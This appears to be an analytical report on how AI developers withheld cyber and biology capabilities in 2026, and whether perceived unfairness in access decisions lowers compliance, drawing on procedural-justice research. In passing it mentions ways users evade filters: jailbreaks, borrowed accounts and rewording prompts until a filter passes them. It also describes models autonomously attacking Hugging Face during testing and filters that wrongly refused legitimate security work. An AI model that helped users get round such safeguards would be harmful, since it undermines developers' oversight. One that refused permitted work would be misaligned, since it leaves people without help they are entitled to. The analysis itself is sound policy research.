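# Withholding AI capabilities: perceived legitimacy and compliance with safety measures

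## What it means to withhold an AI capability, and why acceptance matters

Withholding an AI capability means keeping an existing capability from some or all potential users because of the harm it could do. On June 9, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic released one underlying model as two products with the same price but different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run critical infrastructure. When a Fable 5 user asks about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a filter usually sends the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. Mythos 5 users get the full model's answers on cybersecurity. Anthropic's reason was that a model that can find software flaws for the software's owner can also find them for an attacker.

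The company's early data showed the fallback in under 5% of sessions, so most members of the public would have noticed little. It would have been much more noticeable to a security engineer, whose ordinary work is what the filter is designed to detect.

Restricting an AI capability to selected organisations depends on people's cooperation as well as technical controls. Filters block many requests, but the selected organisations must also guard their access, the people excluded must not look for workarounds, and legislators must tolerate the arrangement. People who think the selection is unfair may be less willing to cooperate. Researchers would need to establish how much less willing they are, and whether perceived unfairness has any effect beyond that of lacking the capability.

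### Four forms of withholding

In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) divided access to an AI model into three elements: the part of the model on offer (such as its outputs or its weights, the numbers that training produces), what a person may do with that part, and which group the person belongs to. In 2026, developers also relied heavily on a fourth element, time. With time added, that year's restrictions fall into four forms.

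A developer can decline to release a model at all. In the nearest case, OpenAI deactivated an unnamed model that had played a key role in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's models carried out the attack autonomously during testing in July 2026. When nobody gets a model, outsiders have no favoured group to compare themselves with, unless the developer's own staff keep using it.

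Releasing a model only to a chosen group immediately invites comparison between those who have access and those who don't. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave to named partners and more than 40 other organisations but did not plan to make generally available. When recipients have to pass a check, this kind of release is usually called vetted access. It needs a rule for deciding who gets access, such as a chosen list, fixed criteria, a queue or even a lottery.

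Fable 5 is an example of releasing a product but refusing some requests. Everyone can have the product, and the restriction depends on the request, not the user. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filters deliberately block so that fewer harmful ones get through. The same rule applies to every account but mainly affects people in a few occupations, so this kind of restriction can seem fair to most users and unfair to a penetration tester.

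The fourth form is delay. At the US government's request, OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models on June 26 only to a small group of trusted partners, and *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) promised general availability in the coming weeks. People outside the group lose only time. For most purposes that loss is mild, but a few weeks can matter to someone defending a network against attackers who already have good tools.

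Actual launches mix these forms of withholding. GPT-6 Astra arrived some weeks late, after OpenAI paused work to strengthen its internal safeguards. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that it went first to organisations in an access programme, with paying subscribers to follow within days, while the strongest cybersecurity functions were limited to a small group of testers. The model could also refuse legitimate security work by mistake. Someone annoyed by that launch might object to the wait, the tester-only functions or the refusals, and a survey question about "the restriction" would not show which.

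The dates below come from the developers' own announcements, including OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) for the February and April 14 dates and its *Safety overview* (2026) for September.

| Date (2026) | Who restricted access | Model or programme |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | Trusted Access for Cyber |
| April 7 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview |
| April 14 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber |
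| June 9 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| June 12 to 30 | US government | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| June 26 | OpenAI, at the US government's request | GPT-5.6 |
| September 3 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |
| October 6 | Anthropic | Cyber Verification Program (expanded) |

Anthropic has kept the June 9 pairing in later generations. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a release for vetted organisations that uses the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2.

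### What a refused applicant might think

Suppose a security engineer at a regional hospital applies for vetted access to a Mythos-like model and is refused. She can make at least four separate judgements about the refusal, which people ordinarily don't distinguish when they talk about "unfairness".

*Outcome favourability* is how far a decision matches what the person wanted. For a person who wanted access to a withheld capability and has none, the outcome is unfavourable. She can judge this without having an opinion about the developer or how anyone else was treated.

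*Distributive fairness* is how fair people consider the final allocation. The launch partners for Mythos Preview included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and the engineer may think that a bank with a large security staff needs the model less than a hospital does. Or she may think that the maker of a common operating system should come first, because a flaw in that system exposes every hospital that runs it. In that case she regards the distribution as fair even though it left her out.

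*Procedural fairness* is how fairly people think a decision was made. The engineer might ask whether she could have known the criteria in advance, whether the developer applied them to everyone, and whether anybody would correct a mistake in her file. OpenAI has said that it wants "clear, objective criteria" for access to its cybersecurity models. It also declined to name the organisations that received Astra's full cyber functions. Without those names, an applicant can compare her case only with published criteria and not with the recipients' cases.

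*Perceived legitimacy* is the belief that an authority has the right to make a decision and that it ought to be obeyed. With a private company, people can easily hold the first belief without the second. The engineer may accept that a firm can choose its customers and still feel no duty to refuse if a colleague at another hospital offers to let her use an account.

A person's judgement of the outcome can change separately from her judgement of the procedure. If a friend at the developer quietly reverses a decision to refuse her access, she gets a favourable outcome through a worse procedure. If she loses in an honest lottery, the outcome is unfavourable, but she may well accept the procedure.

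The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) affirmed that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but said this order did not meet that standard. Anthropic complied, although it objected to the procedure and even more to the outcome. It accepted the government's right to decide, at least in principle, but because the order had the force of law, the episode cannot show whether that acceptance contributed to its compliance.

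### Compliance, trust and political support

Compliance means following a restriction in practice, which is different from saying one accepts it. Evasion, its opposite, means getting a withheld capability by breaking the restriction's rules, for example through a false statement on an application, a borrowed account or a jailbreak (a prompt that bypasses the safeguards). Substitution means lawfully switching to another product that lacks the restriction, which can also defeat the restriction's purpose. Trust is the expectation that a developer or government will act honestly and competently where outsiders cannot check. Political support includes votes, lobbying and public backing for the laws and officials behind a restriction.

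These matter to different degrees in different groups. Ordinary users are numerous, but the filters require little of most of them, so they have influence mainly through opinion and politics. Their opinions were mixed from the start. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that restricting Mythos "sounds necessary to me". Two months later, Barlow (2026) reported in *'Releasing a model this capable comes with risks'* that early users were calling the Fable 5 launch a "preview of AI inequality". The second remark reads as a complaint about distribution, and neither remark shows what anyone went on to do.

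Security and biology professionals are a smaller group with more at stake, because they want the withheld functions for their daily work. Some of them have the skill to get round a filter. Developers also need their help finding jailbreaks. Anthropic, for example, opened a channel to collect jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws. A researcher who has lost trust in the company can keep a jailbreak private or publish it instead of reporting it, even if they never use it to attack anyone.

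Firms with vetted access must protect it from thieves and from their own careless staff. Customers must accept conditions such as the 30-day storage of their traffic, which Anthropic acknowledged "carries real costs for us with customers". Competitors decide whether to impose similar restrictions or sell to the people another firm has refused. Governments can order a restriction, as the US government did in June, or decline to cooperate with one they believe has left their own hospitals and banks exposed.

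Anthropic expects criminals who could profit from cyberattacks to try hard to break its safeguards, and a fairer application process would probably not dissuade them. Any effect of fairness on compliance must therefore come from people who would otherwise be inclined to follow the rules.

Such people can support a restriction and still evade it. At launch, Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, and Anthropic admitted that the filter was too broad. A biologist who develops gene therapies might think a filter of this kind is right, tell a pollster so, and vote for a law that required it. With a deadline near, she might still reword a routine question about the shell of a harmless virus until the filter lets it through. Pollsters would count her as a supporter, though the developer might find a violation in its logs.

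OpenAI, by contrast, did what the government asked over GPT-5.6 but objected in public, writing that such a process should not become the long-term default. It said it complied because this seemed the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. Approval polls therefore cannot replace counts of evasion, and compliance is weak evidence of approval.

### The causal claim and its rivals

The claim to be tested is that when people see an allocation as unfair, they see whoever made it as less legitimate, and that this makes them less likely to comply. Either step can fail. The hospital engineer may resent one bad decision but still believe that the developer has the right to decide. Or she may stop believing that but comply anyway, because evasion is difficult and she has patients' records to protect. Lower perceived legitimacy might also lead to political opposition without reducing compliance,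 which is plausible wherever filters enforce most of the restrictions.

A simple inequality shows where the rival explanations enter. Let *G* be the value to a person of the withheld capability and *H* the value of the best lawful substitute. Let *C* be the effort that evasion takes, *p* the chance that the developer catches it, *S* the penalty, and *L* the weight the person gives to a felt duty to obey. She evades when

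*G* − *H* > *C* + *pS* + *L*.

The legitimacy claim is about *L*. Suppose *G* − *H* is 10 in arbitrary units and *C* + *pS* is 6. If unfair treatment cuts *L* from 5 to 3, the right-hand side drops from 11 to 9 and she begins to evade. If evasion is easy and carries little risk, with *C* + *pS* at 2, she evades in both cases. If it is very hard or risky, with *C* + *pS* at 12, she evades in neither. On this reasoning, fairness changes behaviour only among people close to the threshold between complying and evading, and how many such people there are is an empirical question.

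One rival explanation is that people react to losing the capability, the *G* in the inequality, and care little about how they lost it. If so, applicants who lose an honest lottery should evade the restriction about as often as equally needy applicants whom a developer passed over in favour of its business partners.

Another explanation is that people comply mainly because they might be caught. Developers try to make detection more likely. OpenAI reviews flagged accounts across many conversations, and Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks take so much time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. If deterrence explains compliance, evasion should fall when monitoring improves and stay flat when only access decisions become fairer.

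The remaining rival explanation is that substitutes are available. While responding to the attack by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's models, which refused to help, and then switched to an open-weight Chinese model. Users can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without the developer's supervision, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters cannot restrict it. Hugging Face said it switched because of the refusals. Forlini's account contains no complaint about unfair selection, and Hugging Face broke no rule. The company was also in an emergency, so its behavior is a poor guide to how a customer with time to apply for access would act.

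Substitutes for a withheld model may be closer to it in capability than you would guess from their names. The June order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and, in one case, obtained code that exploited a software flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in that result, since it wanted its product back on sale. But for tasks where the result holds, *H* is about equal to *G* and nobody has much reason to evade the restriction, however unfair the allocation is.

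These explanations are hard to tell apart because a refusal can itself make a procedure look unfair. If rejected applicants both complain more about the process and evade more often, the refusal alone could have caused both. The June suspension doesn't separate the explanations either, because every Fable 5 user lost the model at once, after a process that Anthropic publicly disputed, while competing products stayed on sale. A customer who left that month could have done so for any of the reasons above. A cleaner comparison would give people the same refusal, monitoring and alternatives, vary only how the decision was made, and record what they do as well as what they say.

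Why people evade a restriction matters to anyone designing one, because each explanation calls for a different remedy. If people evade it because they think it is unfair, the developer should change the allocation rule or the way it handles applications. If they evade it because of the loss of the capability itself, a narrower filter will achieve more. If deterrence is too weak, the developer needs better monitoring. If the cause is the availability of substitutes, one developer can do little alone, and a fairer queue for its own model would not bring back an applicant who has already downloaded another developer's model.

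## Estimating how far unfairness reduces compliance

In the inequality above, the legitimacy claim is about *L*, the weight that a person gives to a felt duty to obey. Most of the evidence on that duty comes from policing and local politics, where researchers have studied for decades whether people are more willing to do what an authority asks if they think it acts fairly. AI developers differ from police forces, so numbers from those fields give only a rough idea of what a developer should expect. They are still enough to rule out some extreme views, including the hope that a fair process would leave most excluded people content with their exclusion.

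### The theory of procedural fairness

*Procedural Justice* (1975), by the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker, argued that people in a dispute value a procedure that lets them present their own case, partly because a hearing improves their chance of a good result. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal later proposed six criteria for a fair procedure. It should treat people consistently, suppress the decision-maker's bias, use accurate information, allow the correction of mistakes, represent the people it affects and meet ordinary ethical standards. A developer that publishes its access criteria but gives the refused hospital engineer no way to fix an error in her file does well on consistency but badly on correction.

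Tom Tyler turned these ideas into a theory of compliance in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Its premise is that people who regard legal authorities as legitimate break fewer laws because they believe they ought to obey, regardless of the risk of punishment. In this theory, legitimacy comes mainly from fair treatment. In the inequality, fairness raises *L*, and a high *L* keeps people compliant even when the chance of detection *p* is close to zero. This sense of duty would be very useful to a developer, which cannot investigate every suspicious prompt.

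Tyler argues that a fair procedure creates a duty to obey because it shows people that the authority respects them. *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) describes the theory as applying to power-holders who represent a group that people feel they belong to. A police force represents a town or a country, but a software company, perhaps a foreign one, doesn't represent the hospital engineer in any similar sense, so equally fair treatment may create a weaker duty to obey it. A government that ordered the restriction might create a stronger duty, at least among its own citizens.

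Tyler's own evidence came from a panel survey in Chicago, which questioned the same residents more than once. A panel can show whether people who think well of the police at one interview report less lawbreaking at the next, but not whether the good opinion caused the good behaviour. A strict upbringing could produce both, and someone who likes to appear respectable may overstate both their regard for the police and their obedience to the law.

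### What the surveys have found

Tyler's book prompted many similar surveys. *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) pooled 64 studies covering about 112,000 people. Perceived procedural fairness correlated at .47 with perceived legitimacy, but compliance correlated at only .14 with legitimacy and .10 with procedural fairness. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 22%, 2% and 1% for these three pairs.

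The first of the three figures is probably too high. Many studies measured legitimacy partly by asking people whether they trusted the police, and people who have just rated the police as fair and respectful tend to say yes. The other two figures are more informative for a developer because they relate opinions to behavior, or at least to intended behavior.

A correlation of .10 sounds negligible, but it can matter when the behaviour in question is rare. Suppose that 10% of refused applicants go on to evade a restriction, and that half of all refused applicants think the process was fair. If *r* is the correlation between thinking so and complying, and *q* is the overall share who evade, the gap in evasion between the two halves is

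2*r*√(*q*(1 − *q*)).

With *r* at .10 and *q* at .10, about 7% of those who thought the process fair would evade, compared with 13% of the others, a gap of 6 percentage points. A security team would notice a difference of that size, but the calculation doesn't explain why the two groups differ.

One reason for doubt is that many of the studies questioned people only once, about their current opinion of the police and their past offences. An arrest can worsen a person's opinion of the police, so the offence may have led to the opinion rather than the reverse. Walters and Bolger therefore separately analysed the 12 samples from studies that had followed people over time. In these, the link from procedural fairness to legitimacy was 0.32, and the link from legitimacy to compliance was 0.22. Multiplying them gives an indirect effect of about 0.07 standard deviations of compliance for each standard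 deviation of perceived fairness. The direct link from fairness to compliance was indistinguishable from zero. This roughly fits Tyler's theory that fairness affects compliance through legitimacy, though the effect is small and there are few samples.

An earlier study by Walters of 1,142 young men with long records of delinquency gives the theory less support. Those who saw the authorities as legitimate at 18 were more likely to report fair treatment at 19, but perceived fair treatment at 18 did not predict legitimacy at 19. Perhaps people who already accept authority interpret their encounters with it generously. An AI developer's supporters might likewise praise an access process that its critics, after identical treatment, call rigged.

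An AI developer's customers have little in common with young offenders, and taxpayers are probably a better comparison. One of the longitudinal studies in the meta-analysis followed 359 Australian tax offenders. Later compliance correlated at .11 with procedural fairness and .22 with legitimacy, close to the averages for the longitudinal studies. The weak link between fairness and compliance therefore also appears outside street crime.

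### Police trials that changed the procedure

Unlike a survey, an experiment can randomly vary how an authority treats people. *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) reports the first randomised field trial of this kind, which assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations in Queensland, Australia, to either normal practice or a new script.

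A normal test lasted about half a minute. The officer asked the driver to blow into the device and, if the result was negative, let the driver go. Officers with the script greeted the driver, explained the operation and invited questions. At the end they handed over a community newsletter and thanked the driver for obeying a road rule, such as wearing a seatbelt. Every driver took the same test, so a difference between the groups would come from how the officer handled the encounter.

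Drivers who heard the script were more satisfied with the police, by 0.18 of a standard deviation, and reported more compliance during the encounter, by 0.07. An effect of 0.07 means that about 53% of the drivers who heard the script reported more compliance than the average driver who did not, compared with 50% if the script had made no difference. The compliance figure is based on drivers' own accounts, given on a paper questionnaire that most recipients did not return. Nobody checked whether these drivers drank less before driving the following week.

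MacQueen and Bradford tried to repeat the result in Scotland during a road-safety campaign in the winter of 2013–14. They matched Scotland's 20 road policing units in pairs and randomly assigned one unit in each pair to the experimental group. Officers in the experimental units received a checklist of messages to include in each stop and a leaflet to give to drivers. Drivers' satisfaction and their trust in the officers who stopped them fell relative to the control units. Their general trust in the police and their view of its legitimacy did not change significantly.

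The two trials also involved different kinds of stop. Scottish law does not permit random breath tests, so officers there stopped drivers for many reasons and the stops varied in length. Many of the Scottish officers already explained themselves and tried to build rapport. The Queensland script replaced a brusque routine, whereas the Scottish checklist was added to conversations that were often going well, and it may have made some officers sound as if they were reading from a card. Chance or local disruption could also have contributed, since the Scottish trial had only 20 units and began only months after a national reorganisation of the police.

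A developer can repeat the mistake made in the Scottish leaflet by sending a refusal letter with three paragraphs on how much the company values fairness. Such a letter might annoy an applicant who wanted to know which criterion she had failed.

Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) studied more than single encounters in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*. They randomly assigned 120 crime hot spots (small areas with a lot of crime) in three US cities, along with 28 officers, to intensive training in procedural justice or to standard practice. According to the National Policing Institute, they followed each site for about nine months, observed the officers at work, surveyed households and collected official crime reports. Of the three trials, this one has by far the best measure of behaviour.

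The trained officers treated people more fairly and made many fewer arrests. Weisburd and colleagues reported that crime incidents fell by 14% relative to the hot spots with standard policing. Residents were also less likely to think the police harassed people or used unnecessary force. But they did not rate the police as significantly more procedurally just or more legitimate than residents of the other hot spots did.

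These results don't fit well with Tyler's theory. If fair treatment reduces crime by raising perceived legitimacy, legitimacy should have risen where crime fell. The household surveys may have missed an increase, since many respondents had perhaps never met any of the 28 officers. Or the training may have reduced crime in another way, such as by changing how officers spent their time. The trial is evidence that training officers in fair treatment can reduce lawbreaking, but much weaker evidence that it did so by raising perceived legitimacy.

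Mazerolle and colleagues found a similar gap in *Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* (2013), a systematic review of police programmes. They included programmes that explicitly aimed at legitimacy or used at least one core element of procedural justice, such as neutral decisions or respectful treatment. According to Walters and Bolger's summary, these programmes improved satisfaction with the police and a combined measure of compliance and cooperation, but did not improve beliefs about legitimacy.

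### Whether fair treatment causes compliance

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep made the general objection in an exchange with Tyler in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (2017). They accepted that people who report fair treatment by the police tend to see them as legitimate, and that people who see them as legitimate tend to obey the law. But they argued that nobody had shown that a policy of fairer treatment would change either perceived legitimacy or obedience.

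Tyler agreed that evidence from policing itself was scarce, but replied that experiments in social psychology and management made a plausible case for applying the theory to policing. Tyler also argued that police forces could raise perceptions of fairness, that training could change officers' conduct, and that a focus on legitimacy brought other benefits, including more public cooperation in fighting crime. Nagin and Telep responded that the remaining dispute was mostly about what to tell policymakers. They wanted researchers to admit plainly that the evidence was weak, while Tyler thought it was strong enough to proceed with reform.

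Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, explained that their concern went beyond the need for more randomised trials. They argued that a person's view of the police comes from a lifetime of family, community, cultural and historical influences, to which one polite encounter adds little. They also doubted that fair treatment would reduce predatory crimes, because people already regard laws against theft and assault as legitimate, whatever they think of the local police.

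Both arguments apply differently to AI. Few people grow up with beliefs about whether a developer may refuse them a cybersecurity tool, so one refusal could change their opinion of the developer more than one traffic stop changes their opinion of the police. However, many people already have firm opinions about large technology companies. The second argument leaves more room for fairness to affect compliance with AI restrictions. If an engineer thinks it is wrong to borrow a colleague's account to check a hospital's network, she thinks so mainly because the developer has a rule against it, whereas she would think theft was wrong even without a rule. Her opinion of the developer may then decide whether she obeys.

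*Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality*, a thesis, tried to trace the causal steps directly by combining data from the Scottish trial with randomised experiments on online participants in the United States and Britain. It concluded that an encounter with the police affects people's later judgements of them through perceived procedural justice. This supports the psychological mechanism but doesn't imply a larger effect on conduct than the trials found.

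### Separating the procedure from the outcome

Most drivers in the road trials had little to lose from a routine stop. An applicant for vetted access has a good deal at stake, and may care far more about the answer than about how it is delivered. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, tested procedure and outcome together in 27 main experiments and one robustness check, all in Sweden.

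They had reason to start afresh, because most of the literature had measured how fair people thought a procedure was, which need not depend much on the procedure itself. When they surveyed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness in 2009, only 52 reported experiments that changed the actual procedure, and only three of those looked specifically at whether people accepted the decision.

Eighteen of the main experiments used vignettes, short descriptions of an imagined situation. In a typical one, participants said whether they wanted to ban religious symbols in schools, then read that either local voters in a referendum or expert administrators had decided for or against a ban. The outcome was favourable if the decision matched the participant's preference.

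In the other nine experiments, high-school classes received real money, an average of about $290 per class. The money went either to Doctors Without Borders or to a party for the class. The researchers varied how this was decided. For example, an expert made the decision with or without hearing the students first. In all 27 experiments, participants rated how fairly the decision was made and how willing they were to "accept and comply with" it.

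The researchers then estimated five effects, each with its own letter here:

- *a*: the actual procedure's effect on perceived fairness
- *b*: perceived fairness's effect on acceptance
- *c*: outcome favourability's effect on perceived fairness
- *d*: outcome favourability's direct effect on acceptance
- *e*: any direct effect of the procedure on acceptance, which the theory does not predict

Procedure works mainly through perceived fairness, so its indirect effect is *a* × *b*. Outcome favourability has two routes, because people who get what they want also look more kindly on the process. The totals are

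effect of procedure = *ab* + *e*

effect of outcome = *cb* + *d*.

The table gives the figures for two of the experiments. In the first, 312 adults recruited at Gothenburg's main railway station considered the ban on religious symbols. In the second, the robustness test, 1,001 adults from a random sample of Swedes considered a local ban on begging, which was politically controversial at the time. Both experiments compared a referendum with a less direct way of deciding.

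| Effect | Religious symbols | Begging |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure on perceived fairness (*a*) | 0.285 | 0.123 |
| Perceived fairness on acceptance (*b*) | 0.378 | 0.467 |
| Indirect effect of procedure (*ab*) | 0.108 | 0.057 |
| Direct effect of procedure (*e*) | −0.011 | −0.034 |
| **Total effect of procedure** | **0.097** | **0.024** |
| Outcome on perceived fairness (*c*) | 0.196 | 0.258 |
| Outcome directly on acceptance (*d*) | 0.323 | 0.295 |
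| Indirect effect of outcome (*cb*) | 0.074 | 0.121 |
| **Total effect of outcome** | **0.397** | **0.416** |

In the first experiment, procedure's indirect effect on acceptance through perceived fairness is 0.285 × 0.378, or about 0.108. A small negative direct effect reduces the total to 0.097. The outcome's effect is about four times as large, at 0.397, of which 0.074 comes through perceived fairness and 0.323 is direct. On the original seven-point scale, a referendum raised acceptance by a little over half a point, and getting the preferred result raised it by nearly two and a half points. In the begging experiment, the total effect of procedure was too small to distinguish from zero.

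A researcher who had measured only perceived fairness would have drawn a different conclusion. The coefficient *b* is large in both experiments and was statistically significant in all 27 of the main ones. But participants who lose rate the same procedure as less fair than those who win, so part of the apparent response to procedure is a response to losing.

Esaiasson and colleagues describe the effect of the outcome as about twice that of the procedure, but their coefficients show a wider gap. Across the 27 main experiments, the simple average is 0.04 for procedure and 0.33 for outcome. The effect of procedure is statistically significant in only seven experiments, while the effect of outcome is significant in all of them. Most of the comparisons with a referendum also tested a stronger procedure than authorities could routinely use, since few can hold a referendum on every decision. Whether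 experts or elected representatives made the decision rarely affected acceptance.

The gap between the effects of procedure and outcome also appeared with real money, although both effects were smaller. In the nine classroom experiments, the average effect was 0.02 for procedure and 0.21 for outcome. Imagined losses apparently provoked stronger reactions than the real loss of a class party.

Procedure had a somewhat larger effect in one classroom experiment. Classes voted on the money, and in some of them the experimenter openly favoured the losing side and made the students vote again. A fair vote raised acceptance by 0.135, more than half of the 0.249 increase from a favourable outcome. Of the experiments, this one most resembles favouritism in an access programme. It suggests that a developer has more to lose by overruling its own criteria to favour a business partner than to gain by refining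 an already decent process, though one experiment with 210 students is limited evidence on its own.

Two survey experiments on the general population also support the main result. Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports that people found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, while having influence over it generally made no difference.

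The main limitation of the Swedish experiments is that participants only reported their willingness to comply, and none had a tempting opportunity to break the rule. The researchers assigned procedures at random but could only measure perceived fairness, which they acknowledge overlaps with acceptance. The true value of *b* may therefore be lower than their estimate, which would change the split between direct and indirect effects but not the totals. Most participants were high-school students, although the adult samples gave similar results.

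The experiments also dealt with policies that apply to everybody. Esaiasson and colleagues suggest that procedure might matter more in decisions about one person, such as rejecting a building permit. A developer makes both kinds of decision. Withholding a model from the public is a policy, and the Swedish results suggest that public acceptance will depend mainly on whether people wanted the model withheld. Refusing the hospital engineer is a decision about one person. The averages above could understate the value of a fair procedure in her case, because she deals with the developer directly and can see how it treats her.

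### Whether procedure matters more to people who lose

A developer that restricts a capability most needs to persuade the people who are denied access. If fair procedures work best on those people, an average that also includes people who were given access will understate the effect the developer cares about.

In their 1996 review, *An integrative framework for explaining reactions to decisions*, Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld found that the effect of a procedure's fairness on people's reactions depends on the outcome. People pay little attention to how a good outcome came about, but when the outcome is bad, a fair procedure softens their reaction and an unfair one makes it worse.

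Esaiasson and colleagues looked for this interaction and found no evidence of it in their data, so they left it out of their model. In that model, a fair procedure increases acceptance by about the same small amount among winners and losers. Suppose the average effect is 0.04 and half of the people are losers. With no interaction, the effect on losers is also 0.04. If Brockner and Wiesenfeld are right, the same average might reflect an effect of zero on winners and 0.08 on losers, so refused applicants would respond twice as strongly as the average.

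Interactions are hard to detect in small samples, and all but one of the 27 main experiments had fewer than 300 participants. Failing to find an interaction is therefore weaker evidence than finding a consistent effect of outcomes. Still, even if the interaction effect were doubled, it would be only about a quarter of the average effect of the outcome.

Evidence from Portugal falls between the two positions. In *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, Magalhães and Abril used the Swedish design in an online survey of 939 voters before the local elections of October 2017. Participants imagined that their mayor had to choose between restoring neglected heritage sites and making municipal buildings accessible to disabled people. The mayor always chose accessibility. The versions of the scenario differed in whether the mayor had held a public meeting or decided in private,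 had consulted independent experts or only members of the mayor's own party, or had published the documents before the decision or released them afterwards on request.

In all three comparisons, outcomes mattered less to people who thought the process was fairer, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld would expect. The interaction was clear only for transparency, at −0.22, and was close to zero for the use of independent experts, at −0.02. Perhaps transparency lets people who lose out check that nobody cheated, which they can't do as well just by hearing that independent experts were involved. But the differences among the three interactions could also be noise, since each comparison included about 250 people.

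Other research suggests that a fair procedure does not increase acceptance among the losers who care most about the outcome. In the literature that Esaiasson and colleagues review, Linda Skitka and co-workers argue that fairness judgements count for little among people with a strong moral conviction about the outcome. Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist found in survey experiments that procedures made no difference when an issue was important to the people affected. A security engineer who believes that patients will die because her hospital lacks the model is in that position. A fair process can probably win over only the refused applicants with a moderate need, who can wait or manage with a weaker tool.

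### Trust and political support

People can reject a decision and still think well of whoever made it. The Swedish result reversed when Magalhães and Abril asked about the mayor instead of the decision. Procedure had a larger total effect than outcome on satisfaction with the mayor's office in all three comparisons. The effects of procedure and outcome were, respectively, 0.42 and 0.20 for the public meeting, 0.37 and 0.19 for independent experts, and 0.48 and 0.20 for published documents. Procedure also had the larger effect on whether participants said they would vote for the mayor.

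These are standardised coefficients, so their size can't be compared directly with that of the Swedish ones. The relative weight of procedure and outcome within each study can be compared, and it differs sharply. Part of the reason may be that judging a decision is different from judging the person who made it. A voter can dislike a spending choice without blaming the mayor for it, but making the decision in secret reflects on the mayor personally.

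The outcomes in Portugal were also mild. Both projects would have benefited the town, and few participants could have felt seriously wronged by the choice of accessible buildings over restored monuments. People who fear for their jobs or their company's security would have more at stake. The contrast in procedure, however, was stark, because consulting only one's own party is blatantly biased. The participants were volunteers recruited through social networks, and they answered minutes after reading about an imaginary decision. Their answers may not predict how they would have voted months later.

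Evidence from a real dispute points the same way. Grimes (2006), in *Organizing consent*, repeatedly surveyed people affected by a large land-use decision. Those who judged the process fair trusted the authority more and were more willing to accept the result. Unlike a vignette, the dispute was long and had real consequences. The cause is less certain, however, because the study had no random assignment. Residents who already trusted the authority may have been more likely to judge its process fair, as Walters found among young offenders.

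Time scale may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Esaiasson and colleagues accept that fair arrangements could build trust over the long term even if they do little to make people accept any one decision. Neither their experiments nor the road trials followed people long enough to test this. In the road trials, a single stop changed what drivers thought of the particular officers, for the better in Queensland and for the worse in Scotland. The Scottish drivers' opinion of the police in general was largely unchanged.

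### Estimates for compliance, trust and political support

Unfairness probably reduces compliance only slightly. Confidence in that estimate is moderate for stated willingness to comply and low for actual conduct. In the Portuguese experiment, using a clearly fair procedure instead of a clearly unfair one increased perceived fairness, with standardised effects ranging from 0.42 for the public meeting to 0.61 for published documents. These coefficients are on the same scale as correlations. In the policing surveys, the correlation between perceived fairness and compliance was 0.06 in studies that followed people over time and 0.10 overall. Multiplying the two lower figures, and then the two higher ones, gives a rough estimate of about 0.03 to 0.06 for the link between procedure and compliance.

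If 10% of refused applicants would otherwise evade the restriction, that link corresponds to an evasion rate roughly 2 to 4 percentage points higher after an unfair process than after a fair one. This estimate is probably too high because it treats the whole correlation as causal. It also relies on research about police and mayors, which could bias it in either direction. The effect could be larger where evasion is easy and its moral status unclear, as with a borrowed account, and close to zero where filters enforce the restriction.

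For some withheld capabilities, even 20 extra evaders would be too many, because one leaked account may be enough to do serious harm. A fair process would still be worth having for its small effect, but it couldn't replace monitoring. In the Swedish experiments, a favourable outcome raised acceptance about eight times as much as a better procedure did. A developer that can safely narrow a filter or admit more qualified applicants should therefore expect that to increase acceptance more than a better-worded refusal would.

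A single decision probably has a small effect on trust, close to the 0.18 standard deviations found in Queensland for satisfaction with the police. Confidence in this estimate is low because the Scottish trial found an effect in the opposite direction. Repeated fair decisions may have a larger combined effect over several years, as Grimes's surveys tentatively suggest, but no trial described here lasted long enough to measure it. Open favouritism is likely to reduce trust more than ordinary good practice increases it.

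Unfairness could reduce political support moderately, and by more than it reduces compliance. Confidence in this is also low, because the best direct evidence is one experiment with volunteers and a fictional mayor. If the same is true for AI, a restriction could lose support in a legislature while nearly everyone subject to it still complied. Voters risk little by opposing an unfair process, but an applicant who is refused access and evades the restriction risks her account and perhaps her job.

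## What AI users and the public say about restrictions

The estimates above draw on research about police officers, referendums and a fictional mayor. Evidence about AI itself is more direct, but there is less of it. In polls of thousands of people, most say they want safety rules for AI, yet in experiments most people shown a chatbot's refusals dislike them. Both can be true because people who tell a pollster that AI needs guardrails are probably not thinking of their own requests.

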